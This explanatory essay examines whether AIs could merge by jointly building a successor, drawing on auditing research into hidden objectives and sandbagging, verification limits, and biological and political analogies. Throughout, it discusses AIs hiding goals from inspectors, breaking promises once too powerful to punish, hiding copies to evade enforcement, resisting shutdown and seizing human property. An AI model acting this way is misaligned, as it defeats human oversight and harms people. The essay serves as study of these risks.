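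Engineers already write some software to be provable. The designers of FlashProve proved in the language Lean that their protocol works as intended. According to Solberg, they tested the programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct. The protocol, which was written to be provable, was easier to verify than the code that does the heavy computation.

Rose could be complex herself but submit a small negotiating program and keep her own code private. This would also stop Bill from searching her code for weaknesses to attack. But something would then have to make Rose obey the negotiator's verdict. Otherwise she could send an honest negotiator that knew nothing of her real plans, win good terms and ignore the deal. Handing her resources to the negotiator would solve this, but it would more or less amount to agreeing to merge.

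Large neural networks are hard to inspect for a different reason. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always finishes, and in principle Bill could test it on every prompt of a given length. But if it recognises 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Bill can test only a tiny fraction of them, so he needs some understanding of why the network responds as it does.

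Bill also has to decide what to prove. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise the suggestion of running an AI through a theorem prover. They say there is no known theorem that could be proved about an AI in an unpredictable world and would also mean the AI was good for everyone. Two merging AIs have a slightly easier task, since their successor only has to serve the two of them, but they still need to state their goals precisely enough to prove something about them.

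### Whether a trained network has a goal to read

In his early proposals, Dai assumed that each AI has a utility function that another AI could examine and combine with its own. One critic of his argument that AIs could coordinate easily objected that they may have no explicit utility function. Even an AI that behaves as if it were maximising something might encode the goal in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down.

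Dai replied that AIs could merge without writing their goals down, by finding the parts of their networks that encode those goals and building a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would still have to look inside the networks to settle the weights. If goals turned out to be too entangled with everything else, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete the others, provided they were nearly as intelligent, because only they could merge. Elsewhere he argued that self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit goals, since these are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift.

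The argument for legible designs doesn't account for the first legible AI, which would have no other legible AI to merge with and so would take on any disadvantages of the design without the benefit. The argument also depends on how much capability an AI gives up by being readable, which nobody has measured. Dai's other answer is that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values, but they would need to know what values the successor has.

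The most direct evidence on reading values comes from auditing exercises. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour that it won't admit to, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. In a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective, though four teams and one model are too few to establish a general success rate. In another exercise that year, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

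Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools. It could offer ten guesses at the end of a run, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts.

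Tools that look inside the network did worse than that. On the easiest group of models they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent, and on the most resistant models they lowered it slightly. They could still help in particular cases. For one behaviour, a tool that breaks the network's internal activity into recognisable features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22 per cent.

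A detection rate of 58 per cent would be just enough for the cap game if the investigator falsely accused no more than about 11 per cent of honest models. The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had something to find. An investigator that gets ten guesses would presumably accuse many honest models. For a prize of 100, a 58 per cent detection rate would be far too low even with no false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, so a stronger one might do better. But they warn that narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

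Anthropic has since developed a tool that translates a network's internal activity into plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the company had given a hidden motivation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that investigators with the tool were better at finding the motivation than those without it, and could find it even without access to the model's training data.

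Karvonen, Ong and colleagues then tried this tool and two others on behaviour that nobody had planted (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). They searched thousands of ordinary responses for oddities and tested the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

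Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use the tools to read the model's internal activity. None of the tools made the predictions better than those based on the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after another AI spent a night improving the prompts and settings. The tools often revealed relevant concepts but rarely linked cause to effect. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent of the plain-English descriptions stated the link.

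This test was about explaining particular responses, not finding long-term goals, so it doesn't show that goals are unreadable. It does suggest that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to whatever a model picked up by itself. A partner in a merger would have goals it picked up by itself, and it might also be hiding them.

Developers' own assessments are indirect for similar reasons. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic claims that the model has no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, the incentives of training, behavioural tests, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. It attributes that inability partly to the model's unreliability at complex tasks, which will be less reassuring as models improve.

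In the assessment quoted in *Claude Fable 5*, a later model, Mythos 5, did about as well in tests of behaviour as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models, though it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. A company may reasonably release a model on the basis of such a comparison, because it can withdraw the model later. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of Anthropic's published assessment of that model, raises three doubts. Reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever it doesn't write down. The model may recognise tests more often than the results suggest. And many of the evaluators are Claude models, so they may share its blind spots. The review concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

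### Whether the goals stay the same

Even a good inspection shows only what the successor is like at the time. If its goals drifted later, both creators would already have shut down and could do nothing about it.

Small risks add up if the successor keeps improving itself. Suppose each new version has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the agreed goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive 20 versions is 98 per cent, but over 1,000 versions it falls to 37 per cent. Keeping it at 98 per cent over 1,000 versions would require each version to have about a 99.998 per cent chance of preserving the goals.

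The successor could try to prove that each new version will keep the goals, but Löb's theorem limits such proofs. Suppose the new version will act on anything it proves. To trust it, the old version would try to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the theorem implies that the old version can prove this only for statements it can already prove. Each version could use a weaker system than the one before, but that is an awkward restriction on a machine meant to become more capable.

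Cryptographers can already prove some facts about how a model changes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Producing a proof took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than 4 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights. These took at most 131 seconds in a test on 512 tokens. Such proofs could stop a successor from passing off one update as another. They don't show how the update changed the successor's goals, and after a complete merger there might be nobody outside to check them.

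Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of drift would ruin any deal between humans and a young AI that later becomes a superintelligence. In their scenario, people who can still shut the AI down offer to let it grow in return for a share of the universe's resources. They doubt the AI would value keeping promises as an end in itself, because they see human honour as a quirk of our evolution that training is unlikely to reproduce exactly. Once the AI is powerful enough, nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

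They add that a sincere promise from the young AI wouldn't settle the matter, because the more intelligent AI it becomes may not feel bound by it. They cautiously compare this to adults who don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

Even if the AI could bind its future self, people couldn't tell that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a used car that sells for $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones should pay only if at least four in five work. But if the sellers know he can't tell, they'll offer him the broken ones. Similarly, an AI might keep its deals with partners who can read it and break its deals with people. The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but people would have to judge whether those tools worked. People would fall short of the detection bar because they would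 accuse honest and dishonest AIs equally often, which wouldn't deter cheating.

The auditing results support part of this argument, since today's tools are far from letting people predict what a model would do after it had become much more intelligent. The claim that AIs won't have anything like honour has less support, because it rests on an argument about how evolution and training differ. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that weaker AIs may keep deals. While people can still check what an AI does and withhold part of the payment, they can make smaller agreements with it that don't depend on inspecting its goals.

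They are more optimistic about two superintelligences, which they think could build a trusted successor together, much as Dai proposed. Each would have to understand both the design and what it will turn into. This optimism and their pessimism about machines having human honour are both predictions about minds that don't exist yet.

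## Where the biological comparison misleads

No AIs have merged, so people look to existing unions for evidence about mergers, and the oldest and closest of these are biological. Organisms became units in a different way from the one Dai proposed for AIs, although an animal made of trillions of cooperating cells can make a merger look like a natural next step. Some of the lessons people draw from organisms are too optimistic, and others are too pessimistic.

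### Many trials or one decision

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which selection kept unlike partners together. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. The two strains differed only in the fluorescent protein they made, but the green cells grew faster. Every 48 hours, Rogers and McConnell discarded the 30 communities whose colour was furthest from an even mix and started two new communities from each of the others, using about 100 cells each time. After 35 rounds the communities were still mixed. When they instead chose the 30 survivors at random, green cells took over every well.

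The experimenters didn't have to know what made a good partner. They measured each community's colour after it had grown, and over 70 days they threw away 1,050 communities. Two AIs that merged would get one attempt. If their successor turned out badly, there would be no others to replace it with, and neither AI would still exist to try again. So the stable unions produced by natural selection are weak evidence that two AIs would design one correctly the first time.

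They could make up some of the difference by testing designs in simulation. If 2,100 simulated mergers (as many as there were communities in the experiment) all went well, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 700. But this covers only failures that show up in simulation, and a successor that behaved well until it controlled real factories would pass every test.

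Foresight also lets two AIs accept a large loss now for a benefit a century later, or move straight to an arrangement that no series of small improvements would reach. Natural selection can do neither, because each step towards a biological union has to be advantageous when it happens. The rarity of major evolutionary transitions is therefore weak evidence that AI mergers would be rare.

The order of events also differs. In the bacterial experiment, red and green cells started with no tie, and Rogers and McConnell imposed one by discarding unbalanced communities. Rainey calls this *ecological scaffolding*, meaning that outside conditions make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have evolved a way to do so themselves. He expects that the cells would evolve their own ties under continued selection. For instance, if only one in ten new communities resembled its parent, a mutant red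 cell whose interaction with green cells raised this to one in two would spread quickly. In computer models, communities kept resembling their parents even after the modellers removed the scaffold.

Biological partners can start with a weak bond and strengthen it over many generations, but AIs that hand over everything and shut down need a bond at full strength when they merge.

### Unions that left no descendants

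Biologists mostly study the unions that lasted. Suppose 1,000 lineages began to form groups, 100 of them with clonal members, and only ten survived, all of them clonal. A biologist could correctly conclude that clonality was necessary, but could not tell from the survivors that 90 of the 100 clonal lineages had failed.

The same caution applies to West and colleagues' observation that obligate multicellularity has evolved only where daughter cells stay together. This is good evidence of what a union needs, but poor evidence of how likely a union that meets this need is to last. Comparisons with living species that form groups without becoming inseparable help a little because they include partial transitions, but they can't include lineages that died out.

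We have no record of AI mergers lasting or failing. Anyone who argues that shared goals will hold an AI union together because shared genes hold a body together is relying on a success rate for biological unions that biologists don't have.

### Partners that remain partners

Mitochondria have lived inside our ancestors' cells for well over a billion years and still have their own DNA, which selection can favour at the host's expense. Many conflicts inside organisms arise this way. If two AIs built a successor with one set of goals, neither would remain inside it as a separate party with its own interests. It would therefore take the comparison too far to expect a conflict between its makers inside the successor, like the one that can arise between a plant's mitochondrial and nuclear genes.

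A body can produce competitors that were never separate partners. Cancer cells descend from the same fertilised egg as the cells they harm. Rainey's 2026 paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, presents transmissible cancers as the clearest cases. Each began as the tissue of a single animal, but its cells pass from one animal to another and evolve as a lineage of their own. Biologists have found such cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish.

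A successor that ran as many copies could have a similar problem. Suppose 1 per cent of its copies changed so that they replicated 10 per cent more in each round. After 48 rounds they would make up about half of all copies. That would take two days if each round took an hour, but 1,200 years in a human population with 25-year generations.

Software has a defence against copying errors that cells lack. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file, and a copying error would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so the successor could delete faulty copies before they ran. Cells repair much of the damage to their DNA, but they have no master copy to compare it with. The defence is weaker if the copies go on learning after they start work, because learning changes their fingerprints even when nothing has gone wrong. The successor would then have to judge whether each copy's goals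 had drifted, and today's tools for reading goals are poor.

Selection sometimes makes such a cheat useful to the group. Rainey describes experiments in which mutant bacteria that exploited a group could, under the right conditions, also help to found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies. This works because groups in which the mutants are useful can replace groups in which they are only harmful. A single merged AI would have no rival groups, so selection between groups could not make its faults useful.

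### Why copies are not like clones

Clones are the most cooperative relatives in biology, but two copies of an AI may not cooperate perfectly. Hamilton's rule explains which genes spread. It favors cooperation between clones, whose relatedness is 1, because a gene that makes one clone help another helps spread copies of itself, whatever the animals want. An AI acts on its own goals, and nothing requires those goals to count its copies' success as its own.

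Suppose Bill and Rose are replaced by two identical programs, each with the goal "get as many caps as possible for the machine I am running on". The word "I" refers to a different machine in each copy, so the copies pursue different outcomes. Their payoffs are the same as in the original cap game, and each would still do best to keep its cap if its choice did not influence the other's.

Suppose that two programs share no code, but both aim to make the total score as high as possible. Handing over a cap is then better whatever the other does, as it was when Bill and Rose pooled their earnings. Both programs therefore hand over their caps, although they would count as unrelated if judged by how similar their code is. For AIs, how much their goals overlap plays the role that relatedness plays for cells.

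Copies with self-centred goals can still cooperate for another reason. Two copies of CliqueBot swap caps because each gets the other's in return. But this works only when they can gain from a deal. If both wanted the same indivisible cap, recognising each other would give them no reason to agree on who should have it, and they'd need a lottery and some way to enforce the result.

There is a further problem with transferring the number itself. Biologists measure relatedness against the whole population, with the formula

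*r* = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

Relatedness is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the population that carries a gene and *q* is the chance that a carrier's partner has it too. If 40 per cent of the population carry the gene, a stranger has it with probability 0.4, which gives a relatedness of 0. A full sibling has it with probability 0.7, which gives one half, and a clone has it with probability 1, which gives 1. If everyone carries the gene, both *p* and *q* are 1 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. In a world where every AI ran the same code, relatedness would therefore be undefined, because there would be no variation for selection to act on, but two of those AIs could still fight over a cap.

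AIs that can copy themselves may also be harder to police than animals. One commenter on Dai's post about how easily AIs could coordinate noted that bodies make it difficult for people to hide from punishment, while code that can copy itself anywhere might easily break an agreement. Unlike a bee joining a hive, an AI might leave a copy of itself outside a union before joining.

### Greenbeards, or inspection in nature

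Shared fate and inspection do not divide neatly between biology and AIs, because organisms also check each other in many ways. Honeybee workers distinguish the queen's eggs from other workers' eggs, and a legume responds to what each nodule supplies. The closest biological counterpart to a program that recognises its own code is a *greenbeard* gene, which gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them favour others with it.

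Hamilton described the possibility in 1964, and Richard Dawkins later named it the green-beard effect, after an imagined gene that gives people a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. Such a gene can spread among otherwise unrelated individuals because the helper and the recipient both carry it. Many biologists expected real cases to be rare, since one gene, or several genes inherited together, would have to produce the marker, the ability to recognise it and the helping behaviour.

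Some red fire ant colonies have many queens. In these colonies, every egg-laying queen has one copy of each of the two versions, B and b, of a gene called *Gp-9*. Females with two copies of b die young, and workers kill queens with two copies of B when they start to lay eggs. In 1998, Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported that workers carrying b did most of the killing and seemed to recognise their victims by smell. The b version therefore spreads by causing workers to kill queens that lack it.

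The social amoeba *Dictyostelium* shows a less harsh, more cooperative kind of favouritism. When its cells gather to form a stalked body, some of them die to make the stalk. David Queller and colleagues reported in 2003 that a gene called *csA* makes a protein on the cell surface that sticks to the same protein on other cells. On soil, cells with the gene pulled each other into the group and left behind many cells that lacked it. The protein is the marker, the means of recognition and much of the help, since a cell can't display it without also being sticky.

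Cheats can undermine a greenbeard if individuals can have the marker without helping. Suppose each helper gives up one offspring, and each bearded individual receives help worth three offspring when all of them are helpers. A helper then gains 2 overall, while a cheat that has the beard but never helps gains 3, so cheats become more common. When only half of the bearded individuals are helpers, each receives half as much help, so a helper gains 0.5 and a cheat gains 1.5. Once fewer than a third are helpers, a helper does worse than an individual with no beard.

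Bacteria provide a real example. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* release a poison that kills other strains but not their own, so resistance to the poison works like a beard. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues mixed a poison-making strain with a vulnerable strain and a resistant strain that made no poison. The resistant strain grew faster than the poison-makers because it didn't use resources to make poison. It took over in a well-mixed flask, but all three strains survived when the bacteria grew on a surface, where they mostly met their close neighbours.

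In fire ants, the genes for the marker smell and the behaviour tend to stay together because they belong to a block of several hundred genes on one chromosome. The b version hardly ever exchanges parts with the B version, so ants rarely inherit the smell without the behaviour.

A program that cooperated with any partner displaying a certain name or password would be a digital greenbeard, and a cheat could copy either one. CliqueBot avoids this because the text it checks contains the instructions for cooperating, so a program can't match it and behave differently. FairBot needs no marker because it relies on proofs.

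Both programs still depend on the code they read being the code that runs. If Rose can show Bill one program and run another, the displayed code becomes a green beard that a cheat can fake, and cheats would probably do what they did in Kerr's flask. Chip signatures, cryptographic proofs and secure joint construction all try to tie what a machine displays to what it does, as the protein made by *csA* and the fire ant's block of genes do in living things. The biological ties are crude, but they have held against real cheats for many generations, and none of the AI methods has been tested that way.

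### Whether cooperators win

In the discussion under his post, Dai made an evolutionary argument for AI coordination. He said that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, could explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution had, and that some of these minds would coordinate far better than people do. Since coordination is a competitive advantage, designers or competition would favour them.

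A commenter agreed that the range would be wider and that cooperative minds would be easier to find, but denied that cooperating necessarily brings an advantage. Organisms that cooperate avoid fighting over resources, but selection favours an organism that can get the benefits of cooperation without giving up resources of its own. The commenter thought the same would apply to AIs, and expected them to become better at cooperating gradually, much as people have over the past few centuries.

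Dai replied that he didn't expect one-sided cooperation to spread. He had used "cooperation" to mean the kind with a mechanism for ensuring it is mutual, such as the jointly built successor.

That answers the objection up to a point, because a cheat can't collect benefits from a partner who hands over nothing until both are bound. But the commenter's objection then applies to the mechanism itself, which a cheat might fake. The greenbeard cases suggest that such a mechanism works as long as faking it is impossible or takes more resources than cooperating, and fails when an easier way to fake it appears. Dai's prediction therefore depends on whether AIs will find it easier to verify each other than to deceive each other, and we can't learn that from the history of selfish genes or from the wider range of possible minds.

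### Humans and AI as one organism

Some biologists have applied the theory of major transitions to unions of AI with people. Rainey argued in 2023 that such a transition could happen soon and would need no change to human genes. If a law required everyone to have an AI device, and required parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's, pairs of a human and a device would differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their traits together. Pairs that did well would leave more descendants, and selection would act on the pair as a unit. The device would depend on its human from the start, and over time the human would come to depend on the device.

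A legal rule could create a form of vertical transmission, the inheritance from parent to offspring that aphids achieve by passing *Buchnera* bacteria through their eggs. The rule would tie the partners' fortunes together without either one inspecting the other. It would also work slowly, since 35 rounds of selection like those in the bacterial experiment would take about 900 years at the pace of human generations.

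Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions, and compares the proposed arrangement to the early stages of the complex cell. But many AI devices run software that a company updates for all its customers at once. Such an update could erase the inherited differences between families that selection on the pairs depends on. The tie would also break if a child could switch to another AI, as it does when a symbiont can move to a new host. Rainey himself doubts that the information handed down could ever be free of outside influence, and worries that governments or religious groups would use it to steer people's behaviour.

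Rainey's 2026 paper distinguishes three routes. In the first, AI systems that persist without reproducing could reshape the conditions in which people evolve, a possibility he and Michael Hochberg explored in *PNAS* in 2025. This would not by itself produce a new kind of individual, because the combination of humans and AI would not reproduce. In the second, AI systems that reproduce and evolve could become partners of humans, as microbes have become partners of animals, with the same need for sanctions and policing. In the third, AI could become something children reliably inherit, as in the 2023 proposal.

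He also suggests that companies could begin to evolve in a stricter sense than they do now. If a firm stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in a portable AI system, the system could be copied into a new setting and recruit people there, and the new firm would resemble its parent.

Rainey warns that if selection acted on humans and AI together, people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they had made the AI. The two microbes that formed the complex cell didn't end up as equals. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes.

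The biological evidence concerns partners that reproduce together for many generations, so it isn't evidence about two AIs that build a successor once. The warning about unequal partners applies better to AIs, though for a different reason. Selection determined the mitochondrion's position over many generations, whereas two AIs would decide theirs when they chose the successor's goals, and a weak bargainer could end up as badly off as the mitochondrion.

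### When selection among AIs would matter

The biological comparison becomes much more useful if many AIs compete and copy themselves. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources that are typical of evolved creatures.

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others, so it can happen without DNA. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AIs will meet all three conditions, because companies and armies will adapt AIs to different purposes, developers will base new models on old ones, and users will adopt some models more widely than others. He thinks competition will then favor traits that nobody wanted. For example, an AI told not to get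 caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast those that are easier to switch off, whether or not it wants to survive.

He doubts that the usual sources of kindness in nature would help people. AIs would resemble one another far more than they resemble humans, so anything like kin selection would lead them to favour each other. Reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer.

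Boudry (2025) argues in the essay *The Selfish Machine* that the crucial question in deciding how much to fear a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. The answer depends partly on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have produced docile animals by choosing which ones reproduce, and AI developers also choose which models to build on. Hendrycks would reply that competition limits this choice, because a developer who keeps a safe but less profitable model falls behind one who doesn't. Breeders and developers can also select only for traits they can observe, so an AI that merely appears helpful may be selected as readily as one that is.

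Selection could undermine mergers in the same way. Suppose inspectors reject half of the AIs that hide their goals and mistakenly reject a tenth of the honest ones, and that an AI that cheats successfully makes twice as many copies as an honest partner. If the two kinds started out equal in number, there would then be 100 dishonest copies for every 90 honest ones. Nobody would have to design an AI to defeat the inspectors, because dishonest AIs that happened to pass would become more common each time. An inspection method that worked on the first AIs might fail on their descendants, as a greenbeard fails once cheats with beards have spread.

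Hendrycks allows that exceptional global coordination could stop the competition that drives selection. Merging all AIs into one would also end selection between them, because no rivals would remain. But if several merged groups remained, selection could still act between them, and it could favour the groups best at taking resources from outsiders, including people, as readily as those that kept their agreements.

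## Where the political comparison misleads

The arrangements that held rulers to their promises in political unions relied on ordinary facts about people that need not be true of software. A king had only a few children, a debtor could be in only one place at a time, and a country that joined another still had its inhabitants afterwards. Political unions still look closer to AI mergers than biological ones do, because kings and negotiators could foresee what a union would bring them and argue over its terms.

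### Hostages with backups

A king who gave up his son as a hostage couldn't make another exactly like him, but an AI that hands over a copy of itself keeps the original and can make another copy if the holder deletes the first.

In the cap game, exchanging hostages keeps Bill and Rose honest only if each hostage is worth over 2 points more to its giver than to its holder. Suppose they are AIs and exchange copies of themselves. The giver loses 0.1 points replacing a deleted copy. The holder gains 1 point by studying the copy, which shows how the other AI negotiates and where its defences are weak. An AI that cheats and loses its copy ends up with 5 + 1 − 0.1, or 5.9 points, more than the 5 it would have got by cheating without hostages. Williamson recommended giving a hostage that the holder doesn't want, but a copy of an AI is worth more to its holder than to its giver.

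The holder can't convincingly give a copy back, either. A medieval king who sent a boy home no longer had him, but Bill can return Rose's file and keep a duplicate.

A damaging secret might work better. The prisoner in Schelling's story could never take back his confession, which suited a promise he had to keep for life. An AI could hand over a secret that would do it lasting harm if revealed, even if it had backups. But the holder could then threaten to reveal the secret even if the AI kept its word.

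Computer chips have some of the qualities of a royal child held hostage. They take time and money to make, they stay in one building, and nobody can restore them from a backup. But the holder can use them, so exchanging equal numbers of chips would cancel out, as exchanging equal sums of money does. Rose could get around this by putting chips worth 10 points to her in a building where Bill controls the electricity, and locking them so that they run only her programs. Bill could then switch the chips off but not use them. If he switched them off whenever Rose cheated, cheating would leave her with −5 points. Rose would have to check the lock, though, and Bill would have to check that she really needed those chips, so the hostage would itself depend on inspection.

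If the scores are dollars, Bill and Rose could also each deposit $2.50 with a third party, such as a bank, that pays a cheat's deposit to the victim. A cheat would then end up with $2.50, less than the $3 from an honest swap. The deposit has to be more than $2 to deter cheating, but less than $3. Otherwise being cheated would pay at least as well as an honest swap, and Bill might fake a breach to collect Rose's deposit.

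Deposits are less useful for a merger. If cheating would bring in $1,000, the deposit would have to exceed $997, but two AIs about to hand everything to a successor have nothing comparable left to deposit. An AI that gained that much by cheating might also be able to take its deposit back from the bank by force. As AIs merged, they would also run out of neutral parties to hold the money. Hostages of these kinds suit the smaller deals that separate AIs might make.

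The closest AIs come to marriage is building a successor together, which is a kind of heir. A commenter on Dai's post about how easily AIs could coordinate made this comparison because children take some of their values from both parents. Dai replied that people hand over their resources to their children as late as they can, while the AIs he described would do so as soon as they could. Another commenter pointed out that nobles often arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. But a royal marriage left both fathers on their thrones with their own armies, and the heir might die young or never be born.

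### Punishing a party that has no body

Courts can punish people because people have bodies, which can't be in two places at once and which others can recognise. The commenter on Dai's post contrasted bodies with code that can copy itself, and thought coordination might therefore be harder for AIs than for people. The commenter also thought that AIs could act anonymously more easily, and that they might differ from one another more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

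A fugitive AI could be much harder to catch if it copied itself. As a rough illustration, if the police have a 90 per cent chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others, they have a 35 per cent chance of finding all of ten copies and about a half per cent chance of finding all of fifty.

Anonymity would also weaken the threat of retaliation. In the repeated cap game, a cheat gains 2 points once and then loses 2 in every later round. If it can return under a new name and the others cooperate with strangers, it can cheat every time. The others could respond by making each newcomer hand over its cap once and get nothing back. A cheat would then get 5 and 0 over two rounds, compared with 3 and 3 for an honest player, so cheating would leave it worse off unless it valued the next round less than two thirds as much as this one. But every honest newcomer would also lose 3 points.

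The argument from bodies is limited, because a copy needs a computer to run on, and factories, land and caps still have locations. A cheat that wants these things has to keep control of them somewhere others can find it. The argument applies best to an AI that mainly wants to survive, or to a deal about information.

Dai's jointly built successor does not depend on later punishment, because its makers have shut down by the time anyone could break the deal. The remaining danger is a copy that one of them hid beforehand. Without factories or money, such a copy would be weak compared with a successor that owned everything both AIs had. It would be much more dangerous if it had kept the passwords to some of the successor's factories.

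### Who is left to object

After 1707 the Scots still lived in Scotland, and they protested whenever Parliament broke a guarantee they cared about. Most of Ireland eventually left its union with Britain. People who could resist threatened both unions, but they also had the most reason to defend the terms.

If A and B shut down once they have built a successor, nobody is left to secede or to care if the successor neglects B's goal. Only the successor's design would protect the terms. A good design might protect them better than Parliament protected Scotland's, because the successor would not have to please English voters. But A and B could no longer correct a mistake in the design.

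A and B could instead stay in existence to guard the agreement, but they would need to keep some power to do so. Suppose each starts with 50 units of resources, and the side with more units wins any fight. If they give the successor 80 units and keep 10 each, it can ignore them. To be able to overrule it together, they would have to keep more than half of the total, say 26 units each. That would leave 48 for the successor, so they would have merged less than half of what they owned. The successor could also still defeat B by winning A over, with 74 units against 26, just as Weingast's ruler could take from the farmers by buying off the merchants. A and B would also remain rivals who could fight each other.

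People might object to a merger too. If companies owned the two AIs, the owners, their customers and the governments that regulated them would still be there afterwards. They could enforce their objections only if they could still shut down the successor, but Dai expected an AI that people couldn't shut down to refuse to merge into one they could.

### Whether an AI is a single party

Fearon's explanations for war treat each state as one actor that bears the costs of its own wars. One forum member objected, in discussions about conflict between AIs, that the part of a real state that chooses war may take most of the benefits and leave the costs to others. The same might be true of a superintelligence, since it needn't be a single agent.

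In Fearon's quarrel over $100, war was worth only $30 to each side because each paid the full $20 cost of fighting. If a leader on each side kept the winnings but paid only $5 of the cost, war would be worth $45 to each leader, and they could still agree to split the money evenly. But if leading a war also brought each of them prestige worth $10, war would be worth $55 to each. No division of $100 gives both leaders that much, so they would fight, even though they agreed about the odds and could trust each other to keep a deal.

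One commenter on Dai's post expected AIs to be better than states at handling such conflicts between leaders and those they lead. Dai had similarly suggested in 2008 that merged AIs would avoid the agency costs of merged companies. Both arguments depend on how the AIs are built. If every copy of an AI had the same goal and counted the other copies' successes as its own, the AI would be more unified than any state.

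A company today can run thousands of copies of one language model at the same time, each with instructions from a different user. If the copy that manages Bill's accounts makes a promise, the copy that manages Rose's has no reason to keep it, and the company might replace both next month. So it is unclear whether the party to an agreement would be the running copy, the trained network or the company. A merger would also require every part that controls resources to hand them over. A copy that ran a factory and had a goal of its own could refuse, as a general might refuse to surrender after his government has signed a peace treaty.

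### Law among the AIs

Robin Hanson suggested that people could rely on AIs to keep their word to one another without merging. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he disagreed with most of the two dozen experts at a workshop, who thought future robots must have the right values. He argued that people choosing a country to move to look for somewhere they can prosper without much fear of theft or violence, and don't check how its inhabitants answered a survey about values. He thought we should judge robots the same way and want them to be capable and law-abiding.

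Hanson compared the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. People would have few skills to sell and would live off what they owned, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property. He thought people could have a long and comfortable future if the robots used the same law with people that they used to keep the peace among themselves.

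AIs might leave people's property alone for selfish reasons if the same law protects both. Suppose AIs own 99 units of the world's resources and people own 1, and AIs would lose 20 units by fighting one another if the law collapsed. They gain from seizing people's unit only if doing so raises the chance of collapse by less than 5 percentage points, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 units is an average loss of 1 unit. This is a form of shared fate, in which people are safe because the AIs need the law too.

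Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge wouldn't need that law. In the example, a merged AI couldn't lose 20 units by fighting itself, so it would gain a unit by seizing people's property and risk nothing. Dai therefore thought working to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile if AIs could merge. He also thought most of what the universe's resources could achieve would probably go to waste, even if many people survived in retirement.

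The notice for a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), gives another reason to doubt that AIs would need law. Law suits people because they have limited memory and processing ability, are prone to bias, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers without rules. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it. This would apply even to AIs that never merged, though they might still need a way to settle property disputes.

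Other critics questioned whether people should have to choose between law and values. One reader of Hanson's essay argued that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give the robots other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with Hanson that law matters more if each party wants only its own pleasure. But an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that only traded with them.

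Another reader worried about a single AI holding all the power, and thought that laws would protect people only if they also prevented such concentration, which was more likely with many AIs competing. A merger of all AIs would produce that concentration, so Hanson's proposal needs something to keep AIs separate. It also needs AIs that courts can punish, so the argument from bodies is a stronger objection to a peace based on law than to a jointly built successor.

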